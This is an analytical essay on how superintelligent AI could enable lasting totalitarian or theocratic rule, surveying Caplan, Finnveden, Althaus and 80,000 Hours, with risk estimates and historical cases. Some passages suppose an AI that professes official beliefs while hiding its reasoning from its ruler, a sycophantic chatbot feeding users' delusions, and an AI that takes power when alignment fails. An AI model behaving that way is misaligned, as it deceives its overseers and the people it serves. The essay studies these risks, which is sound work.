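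Even a good lie detector would cause trouble for the party that used it. Suppose the party tests 10,000 senior officials, of whom 100 are secret sceptics, and the test is right 95% of the time. It catches 95 sceptics but also accuses 495 loyal officials. A ruthless leader could get rid of all 590, though he would lose many capable people and frighten the remaining officials. He might prefer to replace officials with AI, which would leave fewer people to test but make him depend on the AI's obedience.

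Succession did more than popular resistance to end totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By 1985 so few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left that the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives, and China changed from a totalitarian to an authoritarian state. Caplan argues that these changes happened because the new leaders were unwilling to accept the harm the old policies did, not because the policies had become unsustainable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The new leaders' colleagues could have prevented the reforms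 by considering only hardliners for the leadership, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

Some dictators have tried to prolong their rule by extending their lives. Clare recounts that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up such research. It might also make a longer life unnecessary, because a dictator could put an AI in command of the army and the police and order it to pursue his goals after his death.

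If someone could still change the AI's instructions, this would only postpone the succession struggle, since every ambitious official would try to become that person. The regime might also solve this problem without AI. North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice since 1948, and its third leader shows little sign of pursuing reforms like Gorbachev's.

Foreign rivals have ended totalitarian regimes by defeating them, as with Nazi Germany, and by setting an example. Party officials who travelled abroad could see that people there were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can protect its future leaders from this by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. Caplan thinks this works for a few generations, but a closed country stops learning from the rest of the world and eventually falls so far behind that its rivals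 can remove its rulers at little risk. If it opens up to keep pace, it exposes the next generation of leaders to ideas that may turn them into reformers.

A superintelligence might free a regime from this choice. A closed country with an AI that did world-class research could invent what it used to borrow from other countries, without sending its officials to conferences abroad. The regime would still need chips and the factories to make them, which no closed country has today. Its rivals might also have nuclear weapons, which are hard to overcome even with superintelligence. If the regime conquered all its rivals anyway, it would no longer need to keep up with them.

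Caplan adds that totalitarian regimes could also be stable in a world divided between a few of them, like the three warring states of George Orwell's *1984*. Every country would be equally miserable, so officials would have no better-off country to envy. The greatest danger to such a world would be a breakaway state that liberalised.

Poor information is the fourth limit. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Fear makes such blunders more likely, because a warning can sound like disloyalty. AI could measure harvests from satellite images and count tanks, so a ruler would rely less on officials who are afraid of prison. But better information would not have helped Stalin, who rejected the evidence he had.

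Foreign rivals matter most of the four because they turn a regime's other weaknesses into threats to its survival. Mao stayed in power despite famine, but Hitler's misjudgement was fatal because he had made enemies strong enough to defeat him. A world government would have no such enemies.

### Facial recognition in China

The best-known statistical study of whether AI already helps autocrats is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of about 9,300 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition software and more cameras to use with it.

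Finding out whether the software worked is harder, because officials buy it where they expect trouble. The four economists therefore used the weather. People protest more when it is pleasant to be outside, regardless of local politics. If facial recognition deters protest, good weather should increase unrest less in places that have bought more of the software, and the data showed this pattern.

The companies that won a government contract also benefited. They produced about 49% more software in the following two years than before, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. Beraja and his co-authors conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, because the technology suppresses unrest and state spending pays for better technology. This is evidence against the view that repression always makes a country bad at innovation.

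The study is limited as evidence about a lasting totalitarian order. It measures protest, which, if Caplan is right, was never the main danger to such regimes. The Chinese government was not about to fall in 2014, so the data cannot show whether facial recognition kept it in power. News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country with censorship, and places that buy more cameras may also suppress more news. The software was also primitive by 2026 standards. Private companies developed it while competing for customers, which a state with a monopoly on superintelligence would not have to do.

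Suppressing protest may harm rulers themselves. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), the political scientist Peter Lorentzen argues that China's leaders have reason to tolerate small protests because they reveal which local officials are causing anger. If surveillance cameras deterred people from protesting, leaders would lose this information, though they might be able to get it from AI that read everyone's messages.

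### The argument for lock-in

Lock-in means that nobody, inside or outside, can change a regime or a set of values any longer. For a regime, this means keeping the yearly risk of collapse extremely low. A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has even odds of surviving about 34 years. To have even odds of surviving a thousand years, it would have to reduce that risk to about one in 1,400, and for a million years, to about one in 1.4 million.

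*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that it would be technically feasible for institutions run by AGI to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. No human institution has lasted nearly that long. The argument has three parts, because the institution has to preserve a record of what its founders wanted, carry out their intentions in new situations, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting it.

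Preserving the record is the easiest step, because computers can correct errors in ways that human memory cannot. Suppose an institution stores its founding values in a file of a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year. With a single copy, any given bit has a 63% chance of changing at least once in a thousand years. With 25 copies, the institution can compare them every year and reset each bit to the majority value. An error then survives only if the same bit is corrupted in at least 13 copies in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this happening to even one bit in a million years is far below one in a trillion.

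The institution could store an AI that understood the founders' intentions well, and consult a fresh copy whenever people disputed what the founders had meant. Other AI systems would carry out those intentions and check one another, so no generation of officials would have to pass its beliefs on to the next. The institution would need to be stronger than any opponent to prevent disruption. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. A single actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not need their agreement.

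These are claims about what would be feasible, and they apply to many sets of values. A constitution that guaranteed free elections could last as long as a dictatorship. Lock-in would therefore not make the world totalitarian, but it could make a totalitarian order permanent. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks, alongside human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article, uses a less demanding test. He counts a regime that eventually falls as an existential catastrophe if it has destroyed almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, and as a dark age if those chances remain.

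In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill makes the broader but weaker claim that events this century could affect how good the future is for a very long time, even if they do not fix every detail of it. His Forethought summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible causes including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to alter themselves in lasting ways. He is not confident that any of this will happen.

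MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This would reduce the standard deviation, another measure of spread, by only about 18%. Even someone who takes lock-in very seriously can therefore expect most of the future to remain undecided in 2100.

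### Why lock-in might fail

Values can drift even if the text stays the same. The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it for public schools in 1954, interpreting the same sentence of the Constitution both times. Finnveden and his co-authors' solution is a stored AI that would interpret the text the same way each time. But an AI from the founding period might not understand the world 10,000 years later, and retraining it on that world could change its values too. A regime could avoid the problem by preventing change. Caplan notes that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. However, stagnation is safe only if the regime has no rivals, and it would leave the regime less able to cope with an unforeseen disaster.

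Conflict inside the regime could also end it. Copies of one AI would have fewer reasons to quarrel than a dictator's generals, particularly if they had identical goals. But the calculation with 25 copies holds only if the copies fail independently, and identical copies may all be vulnerable to the same attack. Using several different AI systems would reduce this danger, but they might interpret the founder's wishes differently and fight over them.

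A founder can also make mistakes early on. He might forget to say what should happen after some unlikely event, or give an order that sounded sensible when he was angry. Officials in a normal dictatorship quietly ignore some foolish orders, but a perfectly obedient system would carry them out, which might destroy the regime or bind everyone to something even the founder would have regretted.

Finally, the AI might stop obeying. An alignment method that fails on average once in a thousand years would be excellent by 2026 standards, but it would have about a 63% chance of failing during a regime's first thousand years. This might not free anyone, since the AI could then rule in the tyrant's place. Reliable alignment would help the tyrant, and *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists successful alignment to bad values as a route to totalitarian rule through AI.

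Some of the disagreement is about the concept of lock-in. In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* but complained that its discussion of value lock-in mixed different things together. People's values could stop changing without any ruler forcing them to, and a ruler could stay in power for centuries while secretly changing his mind. A totalitarian lock-in would require the regime to stay in power and keep the same goals.

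The objections are much stronger against the claim that a regime could last a million years than against the claim that it could last a hundred. A regime that lasted three centuries before its AI misread an instruction would have failed by the standard of Finnveden and his co-authors, but about ten generations would have lived and died under it.

### How likely it is

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of a lasting totalitarian order, but several people have tried. In the first version of his article, Clare multiplied three guesses. He gave a 10% chance that someone would invent an AI that gave its holder a decisive advantage. He thought there was then a 3% chance that the first state to have it would be totalitarian or become so, and a 1% chance that this state could use the AI to stay in power forever:

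10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%

That is about one in 33,000. David Althaus, who studies the dangers of malevolent leaders and fanatical ideologies, agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future. But he criticised Clare's assumption that other countries would have strong reasons to resist such a regime. Autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. Althaus guessed that autocracies produce 20 to 25% of the world's output. If they kept that share and never reformed, they might control a similar share of the future. He put the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control more than a trivial share at perhaps over 1%.

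Clare's estimate also covers only states, although a company or a few insiders could win the race and then build a totalitarian state. And it assumes that the regime needs a decisive advantage from the start. A government could instead buy, copy or steal the technology later and use it to make its rule permanent at home. The revised article discusses this possibility and suggests that a totalitarian takeover of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

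80,000 Hours now puts the chance that technology makes permanent rule feasible within roughly a century at 25%, the chance that someone then tries at 25%, and the chance that they succeed at 5%. Multiplied together, these give 0.3%, about a hundred times the first estimate.

Caplan's estimate is higher still, at a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

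| Estimate | Event | Period in which it begins | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, first version | A totalitarian state with a decisive lead in AI rules forever | No limit | 0.003% |
| Clare, revised version | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and makes its rule permanent | About a century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls more than a trivial share of the future | No limit | Perhaps more than 1% |
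| Caplan | A totalitarian world government lasts at least a thousand years | A thousand years | 5% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events and periods. If Caplan's risk were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about 0.5% per century, close to Clare's revised figure. But Caplan made his estimate in 2008 and expected world government to develop slowly and peacefully. He thought it highly implausible that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the others. The near tie between the leading AI companies in late 2026 supports him so far. Someone who shares Caplan's other views but takes a sudden lead more seriously should put this century's risk above 0.5%.

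The rest of the difference comes from the inputs. Keep Clare's original 10% chance of a decisive AI, but suppose that there is a 20% chance that its holder is or becomes totalitarian, because companies and insiders count too, and a 30% chance that the regime then becomes permanent, because the argument of Finnveden and his co-authors is persuasive:

10% × 20% × 30% = 0.6%

This is 200 times the original result, and none of the new inputs is absurd. The last input, which rises from 1% to 30%, accounts for most of the change and has the least evidence behind it. Forecasters can estimate the first input by studying trends in AI. For the second, they can look at existing governments, about half of which are autocratic according to V-Dem, a research institute cited by Clare, though far fewer are totalitarian. For the third, they have only past regimes, which had no AI, and theoretical arguments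 about machines that do not exist. It is reasonable to say the risk this century is probably between one in 10,000 and a few per cent, but not to be much more precise.

### Whether world government would make it more likely

Caplan believes the greatest political risk is a world government, because it would remove the foreign rivals who have done most to end or moderate totalitarian rule. He lowers his probability of lasting totalitarianism from 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. These figures imply that he gives world government at most a 20% chance, since 25% of anything higher would exceed his overall 5%.

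Caplan expects countries to unite mainly out of fear. An agency set up to protect the environment, for example, would need power over a large part of each member's economy, and could gradually become a government. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that the world faces a terrible danger that justifies great sacrifices, and Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could give them another opportunity. He thinks people who want the world to unite against such threats should consider whether unification is the greater threat. The same warning applies to those who want a global authority to control superintelligence.

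Competition between governments also gives them a reason to treat people well, because people and capital can leave, and it lets everyone compare the results of different policies. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving elsewhere. It also argues that voters would probably know even less about a world government than about a national one.

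Nick Bostrom, an editor of the book in which Caplan's chapter appeared, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate countries does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin as a democracy. He worried about what would happen if it later became totalitarian, with no free countries left to provide a refuge or an example.

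Supporters of global control of AI can reply that Caplan compares world government with an unchanging world of independent countries. That comparison is misleading if one of those countries, or a company in one of them, may soon be able to dominate the rest. Suppose that without a global authority there is a 2% chance that someone uses superintelligence to create a lasting tyranny. If an authority reduces this to 0.5% but has a 1% chance of becoming a tyranny itself, the total risk falls to about 1.5%. If that chance is 3% instead, the total rises to about 3.5%, and the world would be safer without the authority. Neither side can measure these probabilities, so much depends on how the authority is built.

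80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the danger, because countries may be unable to deal with the worst risks alone, but says it does not know how to weigh those risks against it. It recommends research into institutions that intrude as little as possible, and into which problems national governments could handle themselves. Caplan would let individuals use new technologies freely while watching governments closely. This works less well for superintelligence, because a private holder might become powerful enough to act as a government.

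The proposals for controlling AI also differ in how much damage they would do if they failed. An inspectorate that checks whether data centres are training forbidden models has no army and no superintelligence, so a dictator who took it over would gain useful information but little force. Capturing an international laboratory with the only legal superintelligence would give a dictator far more power, because no rival would have comparable AI. Member states could make capture harder by dividing command of the laboratory, keeping their own police and armed forces, and retaining the right to leave.

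## A theocratic order

A totalitarian regime can enforce a religion as its ideology, and a superintelligence could serve a faith as easily as a political party. But religious rule takes many forms, and some leave people fairly free.

### What makes rule theocratic

In a theocracy, final authority belongs to religious law or to the people believers accept as its interpreters. The Jewish historian Josephus coined the word in the first century, from the Greek for "God" and "rule", to describe government under the laws of Moses. Believers disagree about what God wants, so in practice much depends on who settles those disagreements.

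One sign of a theocracy is that the clergy can overturn a law they consider sinful, even if an elected parliament passed it. In England, the king is supreme governor of the established church and 26 of its bishops sit in the House of Lords, yet Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 although the church opposed it. A society whose voters choose laws for religious reasons is also still democratic, as long as they can change their minds.

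| Case | Who has final authority? | Theocratic? | Totalitarian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, a largely Catholic democracy | Voters, parliament and courts | No | No |
| England, with an established church | Parliament | No | No |
| Vatican City | The pope | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | The party leader | No | Yes |
| Islamic State at its height | The caliph | Yes | Very nearly |

The pope has full legislative, executive and judicial power in Vatican City, but its few hundred residents live there by choice. A theocracy becomes totalitarian when it also enforces its religion throughout private life and tolerates no independent groups. Saudi Arabia is a borderline theocracy. It looks more like a monarchy that uses religion than like rule by the clergy. Under its Basic Law, the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet are the country's constitution, but the king appoints the senior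 clerics, and in 2016 his government took away the religious police's power to arrest people.

### Iran, the Taliban and Islamic State

Iran's constitution, adopted in 1979 and revised in 1989, combines elections with clerical control. The Leader, a Shia cleric, commands the armed forces and appoints the head of the judiciary. He also chooses six of the twelve members of the Guardian Council, which can veto any law it considers un-Islamic and decides who may run for office. In 2021 the council let seven of the 592 people who had registered run for president. An elected Assembly of Experts chooses the Leader and can in theory dismiss him, but the Guardian Council also vets candidates for the Assembly. The Revolutionary Guards protect the system by force, and a special court tries clerics who defy it.

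Even in Iran, the Leader who interprets scripture has had more authority than the text. In 1988 Ruhollah Khomeini, the first Leader, ruled that the needs of the Islamic state could override prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. A constitutional revision in 1989 dropped the rule that the Leader must belong to the highest rank of Shia scholars, a rank his successor, Ali Khamenei, did not hold.

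The Taliban's system is simpler. After they retook Afghanistan in 2021, they set aside the constitution, and their leader Hibatullah Akhundzada ruled by decree from Kandahar without a parliament. On the morning in March 2022 when the education ministry was due to reopen girls' secondary schools, the leadership reversed the decision. Ministers evidently could not decide the matter themselves. A 2024 law lets inspectors from a ministry of virtue and vice enforce rules on people's clothing, music and prayers.

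Islamic State claimed authority over all Muslims when it declared a caliphate in 2014. Its caliph, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, ruled parts of Iraq and Syria through governors, courts, tax offices and religious police, and his subjects had no lawful way to remove him. Most Muslims rejected his claim, as did al-Qaeda. The group had lost all its territory by March 2019.

All three regimes relied on inspectors, judges and soldiers, some of whom could be lazy, corrupt or merciful. The regimes also had to deal with clerics who interpreted the same scriptures differently. A superintelligence could make a theocratic ruler much less dependent on any of these people.

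### Fanaticism and the record of mass killing

Theocracy is a form of government, while fanaticism is a way of holding a belief, whether about a god, a nation or a political theory. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) identifies three marks of fanaticism: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous fanatics have all three. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. The essay's counterexample is Martin Luther King, a Baptist minister who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

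The essay's historical argument is based on a count of intentional mass killings since 1800. Of 116 episodes that each killed more than 100,000 people, the ten deadliest account for 68% of the deaths, and Althaus and his co-authors consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten. They also sorted the deaths by type of regime and, separately, by motive.

| Responsible for the deaths | Deaths | Share of total |
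|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | Not given | Less than 3% |
| Fanatical actors under any regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors under any regime | 40 million | 16% |

Almost 80% of the deaths caused by fanatics happened under totalitarian regimes. The essay argues that fanaticism usually comes before totalitarian rule, since Hitler, Lenin and Mao were all certain of their violent beliefs years before they had a state to impose them.

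These figures give much more reason to fear fanaticism than religion. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were not theocrats. The clearest religious case near the top of the list is the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China. The followers of a self-proclaimed messiah fought to rid the world of "demons", and more than twenty million people died. The classifications are open to dispute, as Althaus and his co-authors, who are not historians, admit. The figures leave out accidental famines and most of the slave trade, which took place largely before 1800.

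Some readers objected that counting only intentional killings guarantees that fanatics will look guilty. Althaus answered that people also kill deliberately for profit or strategic advantage, as in King Leopold's rule in the Congo and the First World War, the two worst atrocities he does not blame mainly on fanaticism. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it is still hard to decide how much of a war to attribute to belief and how much to ambition. The Mongols conquered much of Asia while tolerating most religions, and may simply have wanted an empire.

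Other critics pointed to violence in the name of freedom. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least half a million people in an anti-communist purge, with American encouragement. Althaus accepts that the United States shares responsibility for this and other Cold War crimes, but he attributes them to fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. Communists defend their own ideal similarly, saying that Stalin betrayed it. Althaus replies that the cases differ because liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press that can expose their crimes, whereas Leninism calls for one party to hold all power.

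This difference is real, but the correction came decades too late to help the Indonesians. A democracy that used a superintelligence against people it considered evil might do irreversible harm before its journalists found out.

### How a religious holder could arise

Existing theocracies are badly placed to build a superintelligence. Althaus and his co-authors regard only three authoritarian states as clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, Afghanistan and North Korea, the last of which is not religious. Together, the three have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. They consider it next to impossible for such regimes to catch up, and note that the Taliban routinely cut off the internet in large areas to prevent immorality.

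They might still obtain someone else's system. Regimes with fanatical tendencies seem to have skilled hackers, according to the essay, and a rich authoritarian country that hosts foreign data centres could seize them. War could also spread the technology. As Nazi Germany was losing, it shared rocket and jet designs with Japan, and the loser of a US-China conflict might pass its AI to its allies out of desperation or spite. But a regime that gets a system this way would probably not be the first to have one, and it might have too few chips to make much use of it.

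A religious movement would do better to capture a government that already has power over the leading laboratories. Most fanatics who have won power did so by revolution, as Khomeini's supporters did in Iran, or by coup. Today that government would have to be American or Chinese. China's ruling party is officially atheist and supervises religious bodies closely, so a religious takeover there looks very unlikely.

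In a 2023 survey by PRRI and the Brookings Institution, about 20% of US adults agreed that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion over all areas of American society". The essay treats this as a sign of how widespread Christian fundamentalism is. But those who agreed may have wanted anything from more Christians in public life to clerical rule, and Catholics, Baptists and Mormons would soon disagree about whose doctrine the state should enforce. The Constitution also forbids Congress to establish a religion. But a president who used AI to get around Congress and the courts would not need a broad religious coalition, so a small sect that influenced the president could matter more than millions of voters.

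The same caution applies to the essay's estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people are ideological fanatics of some kind. The estimate relies mainly on opinion polls about support for violence, including a 2008–09 survey of 19 African countries that Althaus and his co-authors extrapolate to the continent's 700 million Christians. Most people who tell a pollster that violence is sometimes justified never commit any.

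A believer inside a laboratory could gain command of a superintelligence much sooner than any religious movement could. Almost all devout engineers are no more dangerous than their colleagues. The danger is someone who puts a religious mission above the law and has enough access to act on it. Shared faith could also make a plot easier to hide. If devotion cut each person's chance of raising the alarm from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of a 100-person plot staying secret would rise from under 1% to about 61%. This calculation assumes that members act independently, which they don't, and real sects do have defectors. Even so, a small group of co-believers in senior posts seems the likeliest of these actors to command the first superintelligence.

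Someone could also become religious after taking control of a superintelligence. The Roman emperor Constantine adopted Christianity in 312, and Theodosius made it the empire's official religion in 380. A secular chief executive who seized power with AI might also convert in old age, when nobody could stop him from imposing his new religion.

Some faiths centre on AI itself. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it a few years later, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced a revival in 2023. The church is an unlikely base for ruling the world, but new religions can grow quickly. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, repeatedly failed the imperial examinations and then came to believe he was the younger brother of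 Jesus. He began preaching in the 1840s, and his followers captured Nanjing in 1853.

An AI could recruit faster than Hong, because it could talk privately with millions of people at once. The essay mentions users whose delusions grew as a flattering chatbot agreed with them, and Althaus and his co-authors speculate that an AI might persuade people by offering each of them a personal version of some extreme creed. Political power in such a religion would belong to whoever commanded the AI. If a company could change the system's answers, its executives could decide what believers received as revelation, and the believers might never know. If nobody could change the answers, the AI itself would rule the believers.

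### Directing a superintelligence by scripture

Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, expects some people to want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it" (quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier note by Althaus). A developer could try to build such a system in much the same way as existing ones, replacing the written principles that guide training with a holy book.

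The developer would first have to choose the text. Protestant Bibles usually contain 66 books and Catholic ones 73. Muslims share one Quran, but Sunnis and Shias rely on different collections of the Prophet's sayings to apply it. The developer would also have to choose how to interpret the text, because one school can read a verse as a literal command while another reads it as a parable or a rule for ancient conditions.

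New cases would be even harder. The Quran condemns interest on loans, for example. Suppose a bank buys a house for $100,000 and immediately resells it to a family for $120,000, payable over ten years. Many Islamic scholars accept this as an ordinary sale at a profit, while others consider the extra $20,000 to be interest. A superintelligence ordered to eliminate interest from the economy would have to choose between these readings, and one would abolish millions of contracts that the other allows. However intelligent it was, it might find no answer in the text, because scholars disagree partly about how much a contract's form should matter compared with its purpose.

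The system's reading and the clergy's would therefore differ sooner or later. Who rules depends on what happens next.

| When they disagree | Who rules in practice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI defers to the clergy | The clergy | They change doctrine to suit themselves |
| The AI defers to one leader | The leader | Scripture no longer limits him |
| The AI follows its own reading | The AI | Nobody can correct a mistake |
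| A council decides and the AI advises | The council, at first | Members stop questioning the advice |

If the AI defers to people, scripture does little to constrain them. Khomeini's ruling of 1988 shows how far an authorised interpreter can go, and an obedient AI would have applied it at once. If the AI has the final word, believers may come to treat it as a prophet, especially if it knows every commentary and can cite a precedent for each decision. Clerics who objected would have to argue that an AI far more learned than they are had misunderstood their tradition. They could order engineers to retrain it, but this would be an awkward admission that its doctrine came from the engineers' instructions.

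An honest system could also endanger the regime it served. An honest AI that had studied Shia jurisprudence would report that many eminent scholars have rejected the doctrine that gives Iran's Leader his power. A ruler could train it to deny this, but then he could not be sure whether its other answers were true or just what he wanted to hear. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that fanatics who make their AI conform to a worldview may lose ground to rivals whose AI seeks the truth. They add that the system might learn to profess the official beliefs while privately reasoning from evidence, much as Soviet scientists developed weapons under an ideology that performed badly in other areas. The ruler would then depend on a system that had learned to hide its reasoning from him.

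Some alignment researchers hope to avoid these problems by building an AI that acts on what its controller would want after learning and reflecting more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an early version of this idea, argued that building an aligned superintelligence might require enough humility that even a terrorist group able to do it would see why it should choose this approach. Althaus and his co-authors reply that the group could steal the alignment technique without having that humility. They also doubt that reflection would moderate a true fanatic. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people. To accept that his beliefs were wrong, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his wishes might spare him that and instead change the world to fit his beliefs.

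The essay may be too pessimistic about the process. A devout ruler might accept an honest inquiry if he was sure it would prove him right, a possibility the essay raises in a footnote. But he would have to agree to it before giving the system its other orders, and he could stop the inquiry as soon as the answers began to disturb him.

### Attitudes to eternal punishment

In the essay's most disturbing scenario, someone uses a superintelligence to try to make scripture literally true and builds a hell. Nearly all believers would be horrified. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed it, and they point out that Christianity and Islam both reserve such judgement for God. They worry about a confused or sadistic minority, and about a sycophantic AI that would create whatever its user expected to exist.

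A survey of 3,082 adults in six countries examined how many people might support eternal punishment. The analysis kept 1,084 of them, after excluding people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave no valid age or contradicted themselves badly. Respondents could agree or disagree with a statement that people should make a hell if there were none, so that everyone evil would suffer terribly without end.

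The researchers counted respondents as endorsing eternal punishment only if they agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. By that measure, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan endorsed it, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Small samples make the national figures uncertain. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a result of 12% would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. Pakistan's margin is probably wider, because only 13% of respondents there qualified for inclusion. The samples came from online panels and did not represent whole populations. In one American panel, 39% of people called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in another. In Pakistan,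 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only about a fifth of them gave consistent answers to the other two questions.

The questions were also so far from ordinary life that many people may have read them as asking whether they disapproved of evil. Althaus told a reader to ignore the results from the larger, unfiltered sample because it clearly included many inattentive people. The filtered results show that a wish for endless punishment is probably not extremely rare, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power. They also don't show that the wish is particular to religious people, since China's sample was mostly atheist or agnostic and was still in the higher group.

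### Religious arguments against theocracy

Believers have made many of the best arguments against theocratic rule, some of them about whether forced faith can be sincere. Many Muslims conclude from the Quran's statement that there is no compulsion in religion that a state cannot produce real faith by threatening people. On this view, even a superintelligence that enforced prayer perfectly would not increase faith. Roger Williams, the Puritan minister who founded Rhode Island after Massachusetts banished him, argued in 1644 that forcing people's consciences was itself an offence against God. The Catholic Church, which had long defended the suppression of heresy, declared in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom.

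Other religious teachings concern human error. Traditional Muslim jurists often end an opinion with "God knows best", which is hard to reconcile with a fanatic's certainty. In one of Jesus's parables, servants offer to pull the weeds out of a wheat field, and their master tells them to wait for the harvest in case they uproot the wheat too. Roger Williams used the parable to argue that governments should leave the judgement of heretics to God.

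Religious scholars have also challenged particular regimes on religious grounds. More than 120 Muslim scholars told al-Baghdadi in a 2014 open letter that nobody may declare a caliphate without general agreement among Muslims. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, one of the most respected Shia authorities of the twentieth century, rejected Khomeini's claim that a jurist should govern. Hussein-Ali Montazeri, who had helped write that claim into Iran's constitution, was Khomeini's chosen heir until 1989, when he lost that position after protesting against mass executions of prisoners.

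A story in the Talmud raises much the same problem as a superhuman interpreter of scripture would. Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a point of law, calls for miracles to prove him right, and a voice from heaven confirms that he is. Rabbi Joshua answers with a verse from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. One of the lessons Jewish tradition has drawn from this is that God gave the law to people to interpret, so even a reader who knows better cannot take the decision away from them. Someone who accepted that reasoning could consult a superintelligence about scripture and still refuse to let it rule.

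*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, raises the further objection that people who turn to AI as a substitute for God end up worshipping something they made themselves. This objection applies to any system that claims religious authority, including one trained on the Bible.

Such arguments can weaken a theocracy in a way that secular criticism cannot, because its rulers claim to respect the same texts. They would have less effect on a ruler with machine soldiers, because machines that took their theology from him would ignore clerics who called an order sinful.

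### Whether religious fanatics could keep power

Althaus and his co-authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world. Fanatics start from a weak position and struggle to form alliances, because they see one another as enemies and moderates as corrupt. Their certainty also leads them to make mistakes. Islamic State, with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, fought a coalition backed by the world's largest military power, and it wasted resources on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it the site of a final battle. Over time, talented people leave for freer countries, and those who remain don't explore ideas that contradict doctrine.

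Fanatics also have advantages. They are more willing to attempt a coup and to die in it, and their threats are more credible than an ordinary politician's. They are often willing to spend heavily on weapons while their people go hungry. According to the essay, religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than other people, and some creeds with fanatical elements have survived for millennia. Most of the disadvantages of fanaticism take years to have an effect, so they would matter little if fanatics got control of a superintelligence early.

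A theocracy might survive its founder's death more easily than a regime built around one man's ideas, because its text already exists and its clergy can choose another interpreter, as Iran's did in 1989. An AI that kept enforcing one reading of the text could help lock the regime in place. But a fixed text has not kept religions united. Muslims split over who should succeed Muhammad, and the printing press helped Luther's followers break with Rome. Rival clerics might train their own copies of a religious AI and continue the old disputes with better arguments and weapons.

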